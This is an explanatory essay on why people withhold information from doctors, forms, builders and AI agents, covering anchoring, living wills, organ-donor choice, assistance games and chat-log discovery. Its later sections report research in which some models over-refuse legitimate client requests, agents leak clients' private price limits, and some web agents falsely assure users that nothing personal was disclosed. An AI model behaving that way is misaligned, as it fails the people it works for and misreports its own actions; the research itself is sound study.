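The headline figures include anyone who had ever held something back, so one omission counts the same as a lifelong habit. Neither sample was fully representative of the country. People who hide things from doctors may also hide them from surveys, which Levy and colleagues think would make the true figures higher. They also warn that people may have come up with their reasons afterwards. They mention an earlier national survey in which 12.3 percent of patients had held something back because they were worried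 about the privacy or security of their records. That figure is probably a better guide than the 81 percent to how many people would worry about a leak.

In both surveys, people who rated their own health as worse were somewhat more likely to have withheld one of the seven everyday things. They presumably had the most to lose from bad treatment, so they should have been the most forthcoming if the penalty worked. This casts some doubt on relying on penalties.

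### Confidentiality and privilege

A promise of confidentiality encourages disclosure by lowering its cost, whereas a penalty raises the cost of silence. Suppose the valve supplier signs an agreement to keep the launch secret, and this cuts the chance of a leak from 5 percent to 2 percent. The expected harm falls from $4,000 to $1,600. Disclosure then costs the company $4,000 in total, compared with $5,000 for silence, so the company discloses and is $1,000 better off. A fine would have got the same information but left the company worse off.

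Doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients a duty of confidentiality even without a special agreement. If a conversation between a client and a lawyer is also privileged, a judge generally can't order either of them to reveal it. This can deprive a court of useful evidence, though perhaps less than it seems, because without the privilege the client might never have shared it with the lawyer.

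The owner of the hatchback can tell a doctor about the seizure for the same reason, but a buyer who asks why the car is for sale has no duty to keep the answer private.

When people are free to walk away, pressure to disclose may also make them avoid the conversation altogether. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 students at three Massachusetts high schools, found that 58 percent had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said that in some situations they would go without care if their parents might find out. If a clinic insisted on full answers from these students and passed the answers on to their parents, it would learn nothing from those who stayed at home.

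Confidentiality can only encourage people to disclose if they know they have it. *A Matter of Trust*, an article about treating children and adolescents with mental disorders, reports that even a brief conversation about confidentiality appears to make young patients more willing to raise sensitive topics. But young patients are often unsure which topics a doctor may share with their parents, and in one study the article cites, most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

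This evidence is weaker than the case for confidentiality might suggest. What teenagers say they would do may differ from what they actually tell a doctor. They are also an unusual group, because the person they most want to keep information from may be the one who drives them to the appointment. The surveys by Levy and colleagues measure how often adults worry about their records, but not how many would have spoken if the records had been more secure.

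Even perfect confidentiality would not remove the most common reasons people stay silent. A patient who wants to avoid a lecture about drinking expects it from the doctor, who needs the answer in order to help. A less judgmental doctor, or a paper form to fill in beforehand, might help more than another promise to keep the records confidential.

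## What if the party has not yet formed a preference?

A patient who takes somebody else's pills could easily tell the doctor. The stove company and Johnston's shipper also know their answers, and the right mix of penalty, price and confidentiality might persuade them to disclose. Those measures would not help with someone who has not yet formed a preference, because a penalty changes a person's reasons for speaking without giving them anything more to say.

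Ayres and Gertner mention one version of this problem in a footnote to their 1989 article. Besides drafting costs and withheld information, a contract may have a gap because nobody foresaw the event. In that case, they say, default rules can't affect what people do, because nobody negotiates over something they haven't thought of. They allow one exception, for parties who know there will be surprises but not what they will be.

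People can also understand a question and still have no settled answer to it. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to redo her kitchen. The builder charges the cost of the work plus a fixed fee, so saying what she wants doesn't weaken her bargaining position, and none of it is private. Whenever a detail is missing, work stops and she pays $200 a day for the idle crew. She has every reason to answer, but in at least four situations she can't answer properly.

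### Four ways to lack an answer

In the first week the builder lifts the floor and finds an old well. Neither the builder nor the homeowner had thought about wells, so no penalty could have led them to write a term about one. If the builder had insisted on a clause for surprises in general, the homeowner would have signed one, perhaps a promise to pay the first $5,000, with damp or bad wiring in mind. This is Ayres and Gertner's exception. The clause settles who pays, but not whether the builder should fill in the well or put glass over it and light it from below.

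Next, one wall has room for either a bigger window or a pantry. The homeowner understands both options but can't rank them. If she were indifferent, $50 off the pantry would settle the matter, but the discount would leave her just as stuck. At $200 a day, she will pick one anyway. The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006) cites research by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson which found that people forced to choose without a clear preference tend to take the option that seems safer and is easier to justify. So when she says "pantry," the builder can't distinguish her from a client who has wanted one for years.

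The builder then asks how much extra she would pay to have the kitchen back two weeks early. She has never put a price on two weeks of takeaway meals, so she has to work one out. She might say $400 if the builder has just mentioned a client who paid $300, and $1,500 if the client paid $2,000. Her answer reflects a real wish to have the kitchen back, but also the figure the builder mentioned. The hatchback's owner is in the same position when the agent asks about selling by Friday. Suppose waiting a month would bring in $600 more. An owner who would give up $300 for a quick sale if asked today, but $900 if asked tomorrow, would wait in the first case and sell by Friday in the second.

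Finally, she has to choose tiles. She asks for "something warm, not too busy", which is accurate but fits several hundred tiles. She rejects the first six samples and immediately picks the seventh. She already had some kind of taste, but she couldn't describe it until she saw the tile. If the builder had demanded a product code instead of showing samples, she would have given one, mainly to end the conversation.

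It is often hard to tell whether someone has recognized a preference or acquired it. The first six tiles may have led her to like the seventh. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment in which 183 members of Dutch choirs and music associations said where they would want to die, both before and after they read or watched stories on the subject. Afterwards they were more negative about dying at home and more positive about hospices, and those who had watched videos were also more positive about nursing homes. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the stories helped people recognize a preference or persuaded them to adopt one.

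### A price from a social security number

In 1980 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often have no ready-made values on unfamiliar or complicated questions, and that the way a researcher asks can then shape the values they report. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* developed the idea, drawing partly on experiments with bets. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but many of the same people put a higher price on the second bet. They are answering honestly, yet their answers contradict each other about which bet is better.

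Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested how far an irrelevant number could move a price. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay for it.

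The students could end up really buying something. One answer or the other would count, and for the second the price came from a random draw, with the student buying if the draw was below the figure they had named. Under that procedure nobody gains by naming a false figure, so strategic silence or bluffing can't explain what happened. This is what students with the lowest and highest fifth of social security numbers said they would pay on average:

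| | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The students may not have known much about keyboards, so the researchers next used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which everyone heard before pricing it. They asked some of 132 participants, mostly MIT students, whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40, and practice did not close the gap.

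Higher stakes didn't remove the effect either. In one experiment, the noises were ten times as long and the anchor (the irrelevant starting number) came from three digits of each student's social security number. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against each other to hear the noise for money. Bids within a group drew closer together over time, but groups that had started with a $1 anchor ended up far above those that had started with 10 cents. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

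The students' answers were also orderly. More than 95 percent of those in the first experiment valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. People asked for more money to hear longer noises, in stable proportions. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, that something arbitrary fixes their first answer within that range, and that they then try to stay consistent with it. In one test, people heard three different noises with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen all three anchors, but those who had started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents and those who had started at 10 wanted 45.

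Consistency is therefore a poor test of whether someone has a real preference. If the builder asks the homeowner what finishing one, two or three weeks early would be worth to her, she may give consistent answers, such as $250, $400 and $550. If the builder had opened with a different remark, her answers could have been just as consistent but three times as high.

People's rankings seem to be more stable. When the researchers asked participants to rank the long noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, the anchor made no detectable difference. But answers can be arbitrary even when no money is involved. In a test at Berkeley, people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. They would tolerate an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink after being asked about one minute, and 162 seconds after being asked about three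 minutes.

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three researchers suggest that people may not reliably know even whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat.

### Does practice help?

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed a more optimistic view, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. A student who offers $56 for a keyboard because of their social security number is making a beginner's mistake, which they would stop making after buying a few keyboards.

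The noise experiments count against this, since the anchor still influenced people after they had heard the noise repeatedly and received real money for it. But the whole session lasted about 25 minutes, the sums were only a dollar or two, and a bad decision had no lasting consequences. The auction is also a slightly unfair test of markets. Everyone in a group had the same anchor, so seeing other people's bids only confirmed it. In an ordinary market, buyers arrive with different irrelevant numbers in mind.

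Later researchers have also found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the exercise with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only weak anchoring, and none with lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. A threefold difference in prices between people with high and low social security numbers is probably at the high end of what to expect.

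Plott and the psychologists both expect an inexperienced person's first answer to be unreliable, but they disagree about whether later answers will be better. Their dispute matters less than it might seem for a rule that penalizes silence, because such a rule typically requires the first answer.

### Living wills

A living will states what medical treatment a person would want if they became too ill to decide. Nobody has to write one, but American law requires hospitals to tell patients about living wills, and doctors and lawyers have pressed people to write them for decades. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that this policy has failed and that better forms wouldn't fix it. They say that for a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they will want, and put it clearly. The document then has to reach the people making the decision, who have to understand and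 follow it.

About 18 percent of Americans had a living will at the time. In one study of dialysis patients, all of them thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. Procrastination explains only some of this. In two large studies, 71 and 78 percent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. These patients have a preference about who should decide, but a form that lists treatments has no good place to record it.

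People who do answer are sensitive to the wording. In one experiment, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment in the same situation under three descriptions. When the description was negative, 12 percent wanted the treatment, compared with 18 percent when the wording came from an existing living will and 30 percent when the description was positive. During the study, 77 percent changed their minds at least once when only the description had changed. A doctor who later reads one of these answers cannot tell how the person would have answered under the other two descriptions.

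Answers also change with time. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of 11 studies in which 71 percent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods of up to about two years. Illness can change these preferences too. In one study, people wanted such treatment less after a hospital stay, but had almost returned to their original view three to six months later.

An answer that holds 71 percent of the time could still be useful, depending on what the doctors would do without it. Close relatives asked to predict a patient's choices were right about 70 percent of the time, and reading the living will didn't improve their accuracy. But emergency room doctors who had never met the patient predicted more accurately with a living will than without one. Fagerlin and Schneider themselves would still consider living wills for patients whose crisis is close and whose wishes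 are strong and specific.

Patients' answers mostly look less stable in newer research. Earlier reviews had relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed what they wanted at some point. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

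Part of that rise occurs because each repeat question gives patients another chance to change their answer. Suppose patients have a 15 percent chance of giving a new answer each time they are asked again, if only because they are tired or misread the question. After two repeat questions, 28 percent will have changed their answer at least once, and after six, 62 percent. Murali and colleagues also took the highest figure whenever a study reported several. So their review doesn't show that half of seriously ill patients have no idea what they want.

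A change of mind also doesn't prove that the first answer didn't reflect a real preference. A healthy person may sincerely prefer death to disability and then find, once disabled, that life is still good. One trial in the review is more relevant to unformed preferences. It found that patients who initially had no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely.

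Such patients are fairly common. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, another review, reports studies in which between 12 and 42 percent of older patients with several illnesses either didn't want any particular life-sustaining treatment or hadn't formed a preference, because nobody had discussed the alternatives with them. Nearly all of them would still give an answer if a nurse told them to tick a box.

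People may answer broad questions about their goals more consistently than questions about particular treatments, but the evidence is mixed. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for six months and asked how important various aims were to them. The share who gave a stable rating was 61 percent for "to extend life" and at least 80 percent for each of five other aims, such as staying independent or being comfortable. However, fewer than 65 people answered every time, and Murali and colleagues, who studied far more patients, found that general goals changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments.

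### Organ donation in Texas and California

From 1991, Texas required drivers to say yes or no to organ donation when they renewed their licenses, an approach its supporters call mandated choice. In a 1993 Gallup survey, 63 percent of respondents said they would agree to donate under such a system, but Texas repealed the law in 1997. According to the Institute of Medicine, the concern was a lack of public education, since many drivers first saw the question at the license counter. The system also recorded undecided drivers as "no". Virginia didn't require an answer, but its first computer system made the same mistake.

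Recording undecided people as refusals does more harm than leaving a blank, because a "no" can prevent the family from agreeing to donation after the person's death. Suppose 40 of every 100 drivers have no view, and the families of half of them would consent. Recording those 40 as refusals loses 20 possible donors. To break even, the system has to register 20 others who were willing but had not signed up, and whose families would otherwise have refused.

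In 2005 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 120* restored the legal force of a "yes" to organ donation on a driver's license. The Texas Medical Association's *Organ Donor Registry Bill Passed* explains that the computer was meant to leave the field blank if a driver didn't want to decide.

California's experience is better evidence, because researchers could compare organ donor registrations before and after a change. Californians could once tick "yes" or skip the question, but the state then made them choose an answer. Kessler and Roth (2014), in *Don't Take ‘No’ For An Answer*, found that registrations fell. According to the public radio station WWNO (2015), the researchers analyzed 6 million choices from before and after the change and compared them with those of 60 million people in 25 other states. They also found that people are more willing to donate the organs of a relative who never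 signed up than of one who said "no".

The fall is hard to explain if drivers arrive with settled preferences. Anyone who wanted to donate could tick "yes" just as easily under either system, and the new system should have added some people who used to skip the question. The "no" box probably affected what some people decided. The fall doesn't show how many of them had no view beforehand, and some may already have had firm objections, such as distrust of hospitals, that they had never needed to record.

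In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) let people change their real donor status in a laboratory and again found that a yes-or-no question did no better than an invitation to sign up. Earlier research that favored the yes-or-no question had used hypothetical choices, as Gallup did.

### A form that worked

A large American financial company accidentally ran a much more successful experiment. Until November 1997, it gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k), a retirement savings plan to which the employer also contributes. It then switched to a telephone system, and employees had to call if they wanted to join. The company made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect how many people saved.

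*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared about 2,200 people hired under the old system with about 2,300 hired a year later. After three months, 69 percent of the first group had enrolled, versus 41 percent of the second. The second group took 30 months to reach the first group's three-month level. The gap narrowed to five percentage points by month 42.

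The only consequence of ignoring the form was not being enrolled, and the company didn't advertise even that. Still, about 95 percent of people returned it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms and the personnel office sent reminders.

A high response rate alone would prove little, since Texas could also have got an answer from nearly every driver. The savings rates that employees chose are stronger evidence. On average, new employees who had to decide within 30 days chose about the same rate as similar employees in the other group were saving after 30 months. Their choices also varied less than the other group's, after allowing for age, pay, sex and marital status. If the deadline had made people write down any number that came to mind, their choices should have varied more.

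When the company dropped the form, it also added loans and new investment funds to the plan, but Carroll and colleagues think these made the plan more attractive and would have reduced the gap. Under the old rules, someone who didn't enroll at once also expected to wait until January, but that can't account for a difference that lasted more than two years. The researchers compared groups of similar people, so they couldn't check whether any one employee would have chosen the same rate later. Choices at 30 months are also an imperfect standard, because few people ever leave the plan once they join, and they may stick with a rate out of habit.

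### Why the savings question had an answer

Most of the employees seem to have had a rough answer already but put off the paperwork. In an earlier survey that Carroll and colleagues cite, workers said on average that they should be saving 14 percent of their pay, and two-thirds knew that they were saving too little. Making people think about the question isn't enough to get them to enroll. At another company, researchers sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the plan. Over the next four months, 3.3 percent of the 123 who filled it in enrolled, compared with 3.7 percent of those who ignored it. These people needed a deadline, which a rule can supply.

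The savings question is also about the near future. The deduction shows up in the next paycheck, and an employee who finds it too large can change it. That is the kind of practice Plott had in mind. Someone who writes a living will gets no such feedback and can no longer correct the document once it takes effect. *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure* proposes asking citizens about organ donation again at regular intervals. This would catch changes of mind, but it wouldn't give people any experience of being an organ donor.

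Even at the savings company, the researchers wouldn't have made every question compulsory. They think employees should have to choose how much to save, but that the employer should set a sensible default for the choice of funds. Many people know little about investments and tend to treat the employer's default fund as advice. They have a better idea of how much they can spare, and that amount differs between a young single parent and someone of sixty with a paid-off house.

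A small model, which isn't theirs, shows why both things matter. Suppose each person has a figure that they would settle on after enough thought and experience. People's figures typically differ from the average by *σ*, and a forced answer typically misses the person's own figure by *τ*. Someone who ignores the answer and uses the average will be off by about *σ*, and someone who follows the answer will be off by about *τ*. So the answer beats the average only if *τ* is smaller than *σ*. The best estimate starts at the average and moves toward the answer by the fraction

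*σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

Suppose suitable savings rates typically differ from the average by 4 percentage points, and employees' answers are typically off by 2. The employer should move 80 percent of the way from the average toward the employee's answer, and simply following the answer is nearly as good. Now suppose the suitable share of savings to put in stocks typically differs from the average by only 5 points, and answers are off by 20. An employee who asks for 20 points more than the average should get about one point more than the average.

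The model assumes that people's errors cancel out across the group, but an anchor pushes the answers of everyone who sees the same form in the same direction. The model also assumes that each person has a true figure to report. The homeowner might never settle on a price for two weeks without a kitchen, however long she thought about it. In that case, her $400 can't be inaccurate, because there is no true price to compare it with. The builder could still use it to decide whether to pay the crew overtime, but he would mostly be acting on his own remark about the client who paid $300.

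## When would people withhold the answer from their own AI system?

The homeowner's builder earned a fixed fee, so she had no reason to hide her wishes from him. An AI system could be even safer to talk to, because its designers can try to give it no goal except serving its user. In practice, the user must also consider who else profits from the answer and who might see it.

### A system with the same goal as its user

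*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such a system as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. A number, θ, represents what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ and their actions.

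The human and the robot have the same payoff, so they have no gain to divide, and the human gives the robot information whenever it is worth more than the trouble of providing it. Johnston's objection does not apply here because the robot, unlike the carrier in his example, would not benefit from a larger share.

The human may even accept a small loss to inform the robot. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human whose θ is 0.51 very slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to make whatever they like best would guess from this that θ is about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth only 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each,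 worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first to gain 4.1 later.

Economists usually model an employee as someone whose desires differ from the employer's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an AI system is different because anyone who could write down the right reward could program it in, so the only problem is missing information. This is true in their model, which leaves out the company that runs the system and assumes that the human knows θ, ruling out unformed preferences.

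If the agent selling the hatchback worked like this robot, the owner should tell it that their lowest price is $7,000. Otherwise, it might guess from similar cars that the owner wants at least $7,500 and turn away a buyer willing to pay $7,300. The owner would then miss a sale worth $300 to them.

### When the system works for somebody else

Now suppose the owner visits a used-car dealer's website, where an AI assistant asks for the lowest price they would accept. It may run on the same model as the owner's agent and ask in the same words, but the dealer pays for it and wants to buy the car cheaply. An owner who truthfully answers "$7,000" will probably get an offer of $7,000. If the dealer refused to quote a price until the owner entered a figure, the owner would just enter a higher one, such as $8,500.

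Other systems serve both their users and somebody else. A shopper tells a retailer's assistant that she could spend $900 on a laptop. This helps the assistant narrow the choice, but if the retailer sets prices for each customer, the retailer can also raise the price of a $700 laptop to $850. Fixed prices would prevent that, though the assistant could still steer her toward an expensive model. A free assistant funded by advertising might show the hatchback's owner, who needs cash by Friday, ads for costly loans. If a manager can read what an employee tells her assistant, the employee may say that a report takes five hours instead of two.

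Users often can't tell from the conversation whether an assistant is loyal to them, so those with reason to distrust some assistants may give all of them the same guarded answers. This pooling outcome hurts the users of a loyal assistant, which could have helped them more with truthful answers.

### When several people share one system

Users who want different things can have a reason to mislead an AI system they share, even if it sincerely serves them all. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the assistance game to a robot that acts for several people. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, so people may behave strategically.

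Suppose a brother and sister inherit a car and will split the money equally. It would sell for $7,000 today or $7,600 in a month. Waiting would cost the brother $100 in inconvenience and the sister, who has bills to pay, $400. An AI agent that maximizes their combined gain should wait, because the extra $600 is more than the $500 that waiting would cost them together. But the sister would get only $300 of the extra money, so she would rather sell now. If she says that waiting would cost her $600, the agent sells today, which leaves her $100 better off and her brother $200 worse off than if they had waited.

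The sister loses nothing by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which people first choose among the options themselves while the robot watches, and explore how much the loss from choosing badly discourages people from misleading it. If the sister could convince the agent only by selling something of her own at a $250 loss, she wouldn't do it for a $100 gain.

The same problem can arise in training. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These raters are shaping a system that others will use, so they may exaggerate like the sister. To prevent this, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a system they like better by answering as if they had different preferences,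 whatever the other raters do. A looser version allows a small gain, ε. The definition covers raters who adopt a false set of preferences in advance, but not those who flip individual judgments afterwards, since they may only be correcting noise.

A simple average isn't strategyproof. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 500 words, and the developer uses the average, 240. The fifth rater can get 500 by claiming to want 1,800. If the developer uses the median instead, the answer is 200 words long, and the fifth rater can't bring it closer to 500 by misreporting. But the median ignores how much people care. If the other four hardly mind the length and the fifth can't use a short answer, 200 words is a poor choice even though everybody was honest.

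One rater among a million has so little influence that lying is hardly worth the effort. The risk of lying is greater when there are only a few raters or when a group coordinates its answers. The incentive to lie also depends on how often someone will face the resulting system. The hatchback's owner has little to fear if their $7,000 answer later trains a model that helps buyers bargain, because the car will be gone by then. A dealer who sells ten cars a week through the same agent should be more careful.

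### Agents that reveal the limit

An agent that works only for the owner still has to talk to buyers, and it may repeat what the owner told it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. The agents bargained with each other without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

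People seem to have been quite willing to tell the agents their prices, but they were AI company employees trading snowboards and ping-pong balls with colleagues. One buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. A seller's agent then asked $75 for an old folding bike, and they settled on $65. The buyer's budget wasn't much of a secret, since Anthropic had given everyone $100, but people bargaining with a stranger would usually not reveal their budget.

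The trial mainly compared a stronger Claude model with a weaker one. When Anthropic compared the same items across separate runs of the market, the stronger model sold them for $3.64 more on average, and the median item price was only $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Someone whose agent bargains badly, for whatever reason, may therefore never find out. For larger studies of this kind, Microsoft has built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents for made-up consumers and businesses search, negotiate and pay.

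Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether AI agents keep their clients' secrets. In one scenario, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller would accept $12,000 and has told the agent not to reveal this or let on that she is keen to sell. The buyer, played by another AI model, asks for the lowest price and then threatens to leave. Other scenarios check whether the agent will still help its own client, for example by summarizing her notes about the sale.

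Nine of the 13 models Li and Shi tested did fairly well overall, one was in between, and three refused so much that they were of little use to the client. The table gives the share of conversations with each kind of failure, first for the main set of scenarios and then for a fresh set. Li and Shi couldn't score or didn't rerun two of the nine better models on the fresh set.

| | Nine better models | Three over-cautious models |
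|---|---|---|
| Revealed a private fact | 12% / 18% | 3% / 1% |
| Revealed a private limit | 2% / 9% | 0% / 0% |
| Refused a legitimate request | 14% / 9% | 67% / 82% |

Li and Shi also gave the models written rules, such as treating the other side as a stranger whose claims they can't verify. The rules helped some of the better models but not the over-cautious ones. Further training also tended to reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills, so he has a stake in the subject. He and Shi note that a human buyer could use kinds of pressure that their AI buyer didn't.

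Some models leaked much more often in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a larger test with 1,764 scenarios such as refunds, medical bills and private sales. The 17 models revealed the client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. Of all the agreements they reached, 48 percent broke at least one duty to the client, such as keeping confidences or getting approval first. Leading commercial systems may do better, because Liu tested only models that anyone can download, some of them very small, and switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning.

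Liu also measured how much a leak could cost the client. A simple rule-based agent that kept its client's secrets captured 70 percent of the gain available above the client's limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent captured none. For the hatchback, if $8,000 were the best possible price, that sentence would cut the sale from $7,700 to $7,000. The drop to zero follows from the design, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it was revealed and never to go higher.

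### Does a leak matter if the buyer is also an AI agent?

AI buyers have so far been surprisingly bad at using this kind of information. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had AI models haggle over groceries such as rice and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials neither knew the other's limit. In others the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's, as if the seller's agent had let it slip. This is the seller's average share of the available gain:

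| Model playing both sides | Neither knows the other's limit | Buyer knows the seller's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 64% |

Sellers did better when the buyer knew their limit, the opposite of what one would expect from Johnston's model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the side without the information usually opened with an aggressive price, often beyond what the other side could accept. The informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, similarly found that AI negotiators given the other side's preferences took them into account early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals.

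This weakness is probably temporary. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its profit, it became better at bargaining and less honest. A human buyer who learns that the owner will take $7,000 can exploit that without any training.

It could make sense for an owner who worries about leaks to give the agent a false limit, even if the agent is entirely on the owner's side. Suppose the owner would accept $7,000 but tells the agent $7,400. Nine buyers in ten would pay $7,700 after some bargaining, and the tenth won't go above $7,200. If the agent reveals the limit it was given, the buyer pays only that amount. The false limit loses the sale to the tenth buyer, which costs the owner $20 on average, but it saves $400 if the agent reveals the limit to one of the other nine. The owner gains on average if the agent leaks more than about 5 percent of the time. Li and Shi's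 better models revealed a private limit in 2 percent of conversations in one set and 9 percent in the other, though some of those conversations weren't about prices.

### Leaks without words

An agent can also reveal a limit it never states. Suppose it asks $8,000, then $7,500, then $7,250. Each step is half the size of the one before, so a buyer who expects the pattern to continue can infer a limit of $7,000. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists several such clues, including how quickly the agent replies and how many rounds it takes to settle. Giving the agent a false limit of $7,400 helps here too, because its prices will then head for that figure instead.

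Private facts can leak in the same way. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse the web for a user. An agent that signs its user up for an event through a congregation's page reveals the user's religion, even if it never types the word. In 34.5 percent of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it hadn't disclosed any personal or account details, so that assurance is poor evidence that the information stayed private. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of agents that negotiate in groups, found that hints and partial disclosures were more common than word-for-word leaks.

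### Chats as evidence

Even if the agent reveals nothing to a buyer, the company that runs it may keep a record of what the owner typed, and a court can ask for that record. As with the stove company, the harm comes from someone outside the deal.

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to keep all the output data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). In January, Wang had refused a request for "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the deleted chats instead.

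OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, except for data from accounts linked to a list of websites. The order that ended it, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), still requires the company to keep data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A chat that somebody in Ohio deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist.

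The publishers also wanted to read users' chats, and in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he reasoned that users have a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of privacy but confirms that the company complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

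This case poses little danger to any one user. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the 20 million chats came from tens of billions, so a given chat had at most about one chance in a thousand of being included, and the court's protective order limits who can see it. Someone who is personally in legal trouble faces a much greater risk.

Bradley Heppner, a former executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to write reports about his possible defense. He later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read the documents.

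Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed, trained its models on it and might disclose it to others, including government regulators. Heppner also gave up the privilege for anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed in. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Stricter rules about what Anthropic stores wouldn't have protected Heppner, because the agents found the documents in his house.

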